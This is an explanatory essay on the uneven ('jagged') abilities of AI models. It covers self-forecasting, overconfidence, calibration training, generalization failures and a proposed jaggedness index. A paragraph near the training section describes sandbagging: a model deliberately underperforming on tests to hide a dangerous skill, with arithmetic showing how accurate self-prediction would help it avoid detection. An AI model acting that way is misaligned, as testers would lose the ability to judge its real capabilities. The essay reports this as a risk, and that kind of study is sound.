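Some of the poor discrimination may come from the scale researchers ask models to use. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and more than 75 percent of the ratings were one of three values. A scale from 0 to 20 consistently produced more informative ratings. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before it started work averaged 99 percent, which leaves almost no room to rank tasks by how likely it is to succeed.

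Reasoning does not reliably help either. The reasoning models that Barkan and colleagues tested on SWE-Bench Verified did no better than the others on overconfidence or discrimination, and some did worse. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which long reasoning improved models' answers but made the models worse at judging those answers. That study covered only tasks with digits.

### Asking a model what it cannot do

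A model's judgment of whether it can do a task may also change when the wording changes. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had four models write 136 tasks each in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they were sure they could solve. The models confirmed this when asked again. The researchers then made three altered versions of each task by replacing technical terms with others from the same field, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changing the numbers by about 15 percent.

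The models then had to solve each altered task or declare it beyond their abilities. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 declared 79 percent of the altered tasks infeasible, Mistral Large 58 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46 percent. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' confidence came from memorized problems and that they therefore overestimated their ability to reason.

The result is good evidence that these judgments are unstable, but it doesn't show why. Changing every number in a problem by 15 percent can make it impossible, for example if the numbers are percentages that have to add up to 100. The researchers checked only a tenth of the altered tasks by hand, so some of the refusals may have been correct. If the altered tasks were as easy as the originals, the models were wrong to refuse them and were underconfident. It would help to know how often the models could solve the altered tasks,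 but the study's main results don't include this.

In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question they would probably get wrong, and to supply the correct answer. A small Llama model wrote "What is the capital of France?" and explained that it might choose Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked which of several fruits is not a true berry. When given the questions, the models answered correctly.

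A model can write a question it can't answer, even though it has to know the answer when writing it. The researchers suggest multiplying two large prime numbers and asking for the factors, which is easy to set up and very hard to solve. None of the models proposed anything like this. Their explanations sounded sensible, since language models do sometimes repeat popular misconceptions about berries, but they described a weakness that models in general might have and that they did not have themselves.

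This was an informal addition to the study, and Ezra and colleagues give examples but no success rates. In the main benchmark, 15 models predicted which words they would associate with a given word, which requests they would refuse, and which of four exam questions they would find harder. The best model, o4-mini, averaged 73 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models on ordinary benchmarks, averaged 50 percent.

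The part about difficulty measures forecasts of success less than it seems to. The researchers ranked the questions first by whether the model answered correctly and then by how many tokens it used. The reasoning models answered 88 percent of the questions correctly, so in most pairs both answers were right and only the token count determined which question ranked as harder. A low score therefore mostly means that a model can't predict the length of its answers.

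### Knowledge of itself or of models in general

Binder and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B predicted its own answers better than GPT-4o predicted them, which suggests real self-knowledge. GPT-4o had learned the same facts and was the stronger model, so it should have done at least as well if forecasts rested only on facts that any observer could learn. But the advantage held only for simple tasks, and predicting the second letter of an answer is very different from predicting whether a software repair will work.

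More recent work suggests that models mostly know how AI models behave in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models predict their own behavior in tests of behaviors such as flattering users and cheating to get a better score. Frontier models' predictions fit smaller models' behavior about as well as the frontier models' own, and they were equally accurate when the question was not about the model itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* reports that models estimated their own settings, such as sampling temperature, no more accurately than another model's.

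These results don't refute Binder and colleagues, because the test questions were about broad tendencies rather than particular answers. But they suggest that when a model gives itself an 80 percent chance of fixing a bug, the estimate may reflect how hard the bug looks for a typical model. Such an estimate can do better than chance at distinguishing the bugs the model will fix from those it won't, because some bugs are hard for every model, but it would miss weaknesses specific to that model.

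A second model's opinion on whether an attempt will succeed may add little. In the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, all three models made the same prediction before the work began for 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of these shared predictions were correct.

### Comparison with people

People are overconfident too, so a model's overconfidence is not by itself an example of unevenness. Barkan and colleagues had no human results for their programming tasks because hiring programmers would have been too expensive. Instead, they cite a study by Cash and colleagues, who asked people and models for forecasts about trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures. The models' forecasts were usually about as accurate as people's or better. Barkan and colleagues also cite a study which found that most people are poorly calibrated but a small minority are quite well calibrated, so the average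 person is a low standard for a model that makes high-stakes decisions.

People and models differ most clearly in how they respond to their own results. According to Liu and colleagues, models in the same study by Cash and colleagues had trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how they had done, while people did not. GPT-4.1's behavior in the contract experiment fits this finding, but the Sonnet models learned to be more selective.

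*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people (engineers, doctoral students and high-school students). The best model slightly outscored every human group overall. But the lowest-scoring human group beat the median model by 18.1 percent on metacognition, which included stating confidence in one's answers, and by 50.6 percent on self-awareness, which included judging whether one could answer a question.

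Both gaps are hard to interpret. The researchers gave people a perfect score for recognizing their own writing after all three participants in a pilot had managed it, and this may account for much of the difference in self-awareness. The metacognition score includes a questionnaire on which respondents rate their own abilities. The researchers treat high ratings as a sign of skill, which could raise an overconfident model's score. The human test also had only 15 questions about confidence, so it is weak evidence that people forecast their success better than models do.

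The benchmark covers models released up to August 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In a July 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues found that larger models tend to judge their own abilities more accurately, but noted that the evidence comes from few data points and very different tests. They also mention a task on which models were underconfident, so overconfidence is common but not universal. Results for the frontier models of autumn 2026 do not seem to be public. Those models solve more tasks, which would reduce overconfidence even if their forecasts stayed the same, so an older overconfidence figure, such as 38 points, shouldn't be applied to them.

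### Training a model to forecast better

A developer can make accurate forecasts part of what training rewards. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in ALFWorld, a text game in which the model carries out household tasks. At every step, the model chose an action and stated its chance of completing the task. The model tried each task six times, and each attempt's result served as the correct answer for all the forecasts made during it. A basic version of the reward for a forecast is

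reward = 1 − (forecast − result)²

where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Over many attempts, a model gets the highest reward by stating its true chance. If that chance is 0.4, a forecast of 0.8 earns 0.96 when the model succeeds and 0.36 when it fails, for an average of 0.60. A forecast of 0.4 earns 0.64 and 0.84, for an average of 0.76. By contrast, a reward for success alone gives the model no reason to state its chances accurately.

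Training reduced the average gap between the forecasts and the actual success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model completed as many tasks as before. Its ability to distinguish successes from failures in the first few steps improved less, with the AUROC rising by 0.05 to 0.10 depending on the version of the reward. A model trained only to state its forecast in the right format gained 0.02 in AUROC, which could be due to chance.

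Hathidara also found that the model had learned to better predict, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An agent would need that ability to abandon a failing attempt and start over.

In a separate experiment with recorded attempts, training raised the AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86, probably because failed attempts tend to go on longer. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the trained model still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained one scored near chance. The trained model had therefore learned something beyond how long an attempt had lasted, but less than the original scores suggest.

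Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, point out that such training can change how well the model solves problems, so the model may learn to recognize limits it no longer has. They therefore compared each trained model's judgments with its new abilities instead of its old ones. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, balanced accurate judgments and preserved ability better than training on example answers did. The improvement carried over to the unfamiliar kinds of problems they tested. Such judgments can, for example, let a small model on a user's own computer answer the questions it can handle and send the others to a larger model.

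Both studies show that training can reduce the error, and more reliably than experience within a conversation did in the study by Barkan and colleagues. Neither shows that a frontier model would improve as much on long programming tasks, where discrimination was weakest.

Better forecasts could also make a model more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its real ability on a test, perhaps to hide a dangerous skill. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of the questions but aims to score 50 percent. If it predicts that it can solve all of them, it will fail half on purpose and get only 60 percent of the other half right, for a score of 30 percent. The researchers think that current models would miss their target by enough for testers to notice. A model that could predict which questions it can solve would avoid this mistake. If someone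 used such a model for a cyberattack, it could also avoid the attempts most likely to fail and reveal it.

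## Why strengths and weaknesses are uneven, and how to measure it

Tokenization helps explain why models miscount letters, and conspicuous numbers help explain why they recommend walking to the car wash. Neither explains why the same models do so well at mathematics and programming. More general explanations concern how developers train models, how far models generalize beyond their training, and which products people compare.

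### Answers that a program can check

Andrej Karpathy, who applied the word "jagged" to models themselves, attributes much of the unevenness in their abilities to verifiable rewards. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he argues that models have improved most in areas like programming and math because a program can check the answers. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Marking takes almost no resources, so a developer can repeat this on an enormous scale.

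No program can grade a business recommendation this way. A developer can ask people to rate it, but ratings are slow, expensive and sometimes misleading. In the experiment with consultants, graders preferred recommendations made with GPT-4 even when only wrong recommendations were compared, so a model trained on their ratings could have learned to be persuasive instead of right.

The timing of recent progress fits Karpathy's explanation. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, and developers relied heavily on verifiable rewards to train such models. But these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with answers that are harder to verify. This is difficult to measure because tasks without a clear right answer are hard to score, both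 in benchmarks and in training.

Verifiable rewards explain models' strengths better than many of their weaknesses. One line of code can count the r's in any word, and a program that draws clocks can record the time each one shows, so developers could have trained models on both tasks just as they did on mathematics. Whether they do depends on what they think is worth the effort. Letter counting had little commercial value before the "strawberry" example became famous. In experiments by Conde and colleagues, a little training quickly improved it.

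The explanation fits the complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra often misjudges what the user wants. In the Google DeepMind paper *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) also suggest that training with verifiable rewards may make models more uneven, because it pushes them toward specific goals. They did not test this.

### A model that solves only the hard puzzles

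Training a model on mathematics makes its abilities uneven if its other skills don't improve as much. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks they don't. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes him as saying that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people".

Mitchell cites a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, whatever their size. A pupil who understands addition should have little trouble ignoring the extra detail, but every model tested did substantially worse on such versions than on the original problems.

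Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, shows how such a failure can arise in a model whose training data he created. He used the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides fifteen numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid with one empty square until they are in order. A conventional program solved a million random boards, and Bhatia wrote each solution as a line of text, with 16 tokens for the starting board, one token for every tile that moves, and a period when the puzzle is solved. A small language model then learned to predict the next token in these lines.

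Bhatia then gave the model 3,000 boards that were not in its training set. It solved 2,996 of them with exactly the moves the program would have made, solved two with different moves and failed on two. The puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards, and the training set contained about 0.00001 percent of them, so the model can't have memorized the answers.

But when Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from solved, it made a few moves, then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write a period. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 percent.

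The random boards in the training data were nearly always well scrambled. Only about one board in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million random boards probably included none. Bhatia found that the model played almost perfectly on boards of the usual difficulty and much worse on easier ones.

The training text contained the last move a million times, because every solution ends with one, but the move came after a long list of other moves and practically never straight after the starting board. The model had apparently learned to finish a long solution without learning to recognize a board that was almost finished. A person who can solve a scrambled puzzle can't have this problem, because solving a hard puzzle includes solving the almost finished board at the end.

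The experiment shows that a model can generalize to billions of new cases and still miss the simplest ones. It can't show how often this happens in frontier models, which learn from a far wider range of text, including many easy examples. Adding some easy boards to the training data would probably have fixed Bhatia's model. A similar gap in a frontier model is most likely to involve things people rarely write down because readers already know them, such as the fact that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Such gaps could plausibly explain some failures of common sense, but outsiders can't check this without knowing what was in the training data.

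The same obstacle makes Sutskever's claim hard to test. If a model gets a question right, it may have generalized well or seen a similar question before. Mitchell mentions that GPT-4 did very well on a programming benchmark's problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. That is good evidence of memorization in one model, but it doesn't show how much worse models generalize than people do.

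Models sometimes generalize in useful ways. When Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o to count r's, it also became much better at counting m's, but improved very little at counting a's. A person who had learned to count one letter could count them all. Models may therefore differ from people as much in which new cases they can handle as in how many.

### A free voice mode and a paid programming agent

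Some famous contrasts in ability are between different products. Karpathy notes that many people judge AI by the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode, while others use the newest models with programming tools such as Codex or Claude Code. According to The Decoder, he says the two groups talk past each other. OpenAI's free voice mode can get a very simple question wrong, while its paid Codex model can spend an hour successfully reorganizing a large program.

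In one video, ChatGPT's voice mode timed a mile at over ten minutes. It had no timer, so the video is poor evidence about a more capable model that has one. Someone who sees the video and then reads about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may think that one system did both, but the two systems came from different companies.

Opper's repeated car wash question and the Vietnamese school exams both showed unevenness within single models, which differences between products can't explain.

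Morris and colleagues recommend measuring both the model and the whole system, including its tools and interface. They also suggest comparing a model's benchmark results with the unevenness that users notice. If the two differ, users may not know how to get the model's best performance, or the benchmark may not resemble the work they do. A company would need to know which, because better instructions would help with only the first problem.

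### Uneven compared with whom

Unevenness may be a property of the comparison and not of the model. A person can drive through heavy traffic but can't multiply two seven-digit numbers in their head, which would look very odd if computers were the standard. Morris and colleagues accept this and describe jaggedness as "inherently anthropocentric". By their definition, a model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as people is perfectly smooth.

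The objection is correct, but the unevenness still matters because people use what they know about other people to decide what they can leave to a model. We assume that a mathematician can count coffee mugs, so if a model proves theorems but miscounts mugs, people will probably not check its counting.

Machines have long had uneven abilities. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* points out that in the 1960s a pocket calculator could add much faster than a person but couldn't replace an accountant. A calculator's limits are obvious because it only does arithmetic. A language model's limits are harder to see because it will produce a fluent answer to almost anything.

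*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which this uncertainty is the main problem for users. A system can be very good at handling some requests and often fail on others that differ only slightly in wording or length. Even if it is very good on average, it can be hard to use productively because the user can't tell in advance where it will fail. This problem doesn't depend on comparing the system with people.

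### Measuring unevenness with one number

Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness index that uses people as the standard. For each task, they first calculate how far the model is from the human average, measured in human standard deviations:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z of 1 means that the model is one standard deviation above the average, which puts it ahead of about 84 percent of people if human scores follow a bell curve. Any z above 3 counts as 3, and any z below −3 counts as −3. The index is the standard deviation of the resulting scores:

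J = √(average of (z − average z)²)

A model whose performance relative to people is the same on every task has an index of 0. The highest possible value is 3, for a model that reaches the upper limit on half the tasks and the lower limit on the other half.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models and two benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 problems, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

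| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Mathematics: z | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning: score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| Visual reasoning: z | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics z score is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two z scores. This is half of 3.01, or about 1.50, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of 1.82, or 0.91, for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro is better at both tasks, but it improved more in visual reasoning, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak.

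The researchers present this only as an illustration, and two tasks are far too few to show that Gemini became smoother overall. A different second task could have reversed the result. The comparison groups also differ, since the mathematics figures come from selected competitors rather than ordinary adults. Both models would have had a much larger advantage in mathematics over ordinary adults.

The fall in the index also partly reflects the limits of the tests. Gemini 3 Pro was less than one point from a perfect score in mathematics, so almost any large gain in visual reasoning would have brought its two scores closer together. A model with perfect scores on both benchmarks would still count as slightly jagged, with z scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and an index of 0.47.

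The limit of 3 hides very large advantages. A model can take in a novel roughly 10,000 times as fast as a person, but its z for reading speed would be the same as that of somebody who reads faster than about 99.9 percent of people. Without a limit, though, reading speed would determine almost the entire index, and the model's other abilities would barely affect it. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that any such limit is somewhat arbitrary, and suggest tying it to a human percentile or using medians to reduce the effect of extreme values.

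A human intelligence test gives a broader example. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) reports how six older models scored on parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, on which people average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. GPT-4o scored 141 in verbal comprehension, 150 in working memory and 58 in perceptual reasoning. The formula converts these scores to 2.73, 3 (reduced from 3.33) and −2.80, for an index of about 2.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145, 145 and 81, for an index of about 2.0. Nearly all of the difference comes from Claude's much higher score in perceptual reasoning, which is still only at the 10th percentile.

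Such scores need careful interpretation because a test can measure different things in people and models. A person has to remember a list of digits to repeat it, but a model still has the list in its context window, so its perfect score is weak evidence of anything like human working memory. Mitchell points out more generally that people who design exams for humans assume that no test-taker has memorized large parts of the internet. The researchers also had to leave out the tests of processing speed, which require drawing or writing by hand, so the profile is missing one of the models' greatest advantages.

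The index also uses average scores, which don't show specific failures within a task. Bhatia's puzzle model would get an excellent score on random boards even though it can't make the last move. The index doesn't measure whether a model gives the same answer twice or describes its own limits accurately, so a model with a low index can still be unreliable.

### Benchmark scores that rise together

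Models that do well in mathematics tend to rank high in programming too. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between two rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or programming, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. These results seem to contradict Mitchell, who writes that in people, but not in AI, skill in one area often predicts similar skills.

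Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this pattern with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every major benchmark, so Epoch AI interprets it as general capability.

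Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger general factor. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explained 90 percent of the variation, compared with the 40 to 60 percent typical in tests of human intelligence. Taken literally, this would mean that models have more general ability than people do.

Much of the agreement between tests comes from progress over time. The models Krakauer studied range from weak ones from 2023 to much stronger ones from late 2024 onward, and developers improved them at many things at once. Similarly, if a human study included both toddlers and adults, the adults would do best on nearly every test. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its correlations between benchmarks, some of which are also based on few models. For its component analysis, it had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which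 may make the pattern look tidier than it is.

But even a perfect correlation between benchmarks would be compatible with extreme unevenness. The following scores are invented.

| | Algebra | Reading clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 10% |
| Newer model | 65% | 25% |
| Newest model | 90% | 40% |
| Average person | 50% | 90% |

The two tests rank the models identically, and the correlation between their scores is exactly 1. Yet the newest model is 40 percentage points better than people at algebra and 50 points worse at reading clocks. Jaggedness is how a model differs from people, whereas the general factor describes how models differ from one another, so a weakness that all models share hardly affects the correlations.

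Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the general factor. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, so improving it makes a model better at all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

If a single ability is responsible, many odd weaknesses should disappear as models improve, without anyone working on them, but if the abilities are separate, a weakness will remain until a developer trains the model on it. ChatGPT succeeded with "strawberry" while it still failed on "cranberry", which looks more like a case of separate abilities.

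Epoch AI's second component also weakly supports this. It separates models that are good at long tasks with tools but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite strengths. The five models that best fit the first description were all Claude models, so Epoch AI jokingly named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, which did not seem to make its models exceptional at mathematics. However, the component was only borderline significant, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Claude has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so at least the mathematical weakness seems out of date.

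Both explanations are most likely partly right, since training GPT-4o to count one letter helped it count a second letter but hardly helped it count a third.

### Whether profiles are becoming smoother

The best evidence on how profiles change comes from Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, who gave nine tests of their own to six Gemini models. In their algebra test, a model is given scales on which a number of one shape balances a number of another, and must work out what would balance a new scale. One version describes the scales in words and the other shows them in pictures, but both use the same kind of equations. The table gives the share of correct answers for three of the models.

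| Test | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Reversing a list of digits | 55.6% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Algebra in words | 61.5% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Algebra in pictures | 28.2% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 35.6% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 55.1% | 63.3% | 79.6% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that models learned this kind of reasoning much faster in words than in pictures, and that making models larger may not fix the problem. The results for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro fit the first part. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same on the verbal and visual versions, so this weakness, at least, was not fundamental. The gap in the earlier models is hard to explain by verifiable rewards, since a program can check the answers to both versions. It is better evidence of limited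 generalization, although the models may simply have misread the pictures.

Across all nine tests, the gap between the best and worst scores fell from 68.5 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 20.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of this narrowing was inevitable because several scores had reached 100 percent and could not rise while the weaker ones caught up. The researchers say the tests are unlikely to be sensitive enough for future models. They published no human scores for these tests, so nobody can calculate a jaggedness index from the results.

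Models do much worse on harder visual tests. GPT-5.5, released at about the same time as this study, failed about nine in ten items in *An Exam for Active Observers*, though people found them easy. A model that matches people on one set of pictures can therefore still be far behind them on another.

Krakauer's results are very weak evidence that models are becoming more specialized. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 percent of the variation between models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later period includes only four models, and Krakauer says that the change can't be confirmed statistically. With four models and four benchmarks, even unrelated scores would typically produce a first component of about 60 percent. Several of the benchmarks were also close to their maximum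 by then, so the remaining differences between models were mostly small and accidental.

The remaining weaknesses may be shifting from short questions to long projects. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that in 2025 a model scored 93 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, above the experts' 81.2 percent. On PaperArena, a test of research work, the best system scored 38.8 percent, below the 83.5 percent scored by experts with doctorates. The tests and the experts were different, so the sizes of the two gaps can't be compared directly.

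A newer test involves projects that would take weeks and require information from thousands of emails, messages and other files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 did best but met all the criteria on only 3 percent of the tasks. Weaker models missed important files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. The report gives no human score, and a careful person might miss some of these details too, so the 3 percent doesn't measure unevenness by itself. Still, these omissions are harder for a user to notice than an unusable document.

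Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, sees a similar change. After using Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, he wrote that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that its jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The same model still made some simple errors in Humanity's First Exam two weeks later, though Mollick may well have met few in his own work.

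Nobody seems to have calculated the jaggedness index for a series of frontier models on a broad, fixed set of tasks. To calculate it, researchers would need human scores for every task, tests that the best models can't yet complete perfectly, and tasks chosen for reasons other than that models fail them.
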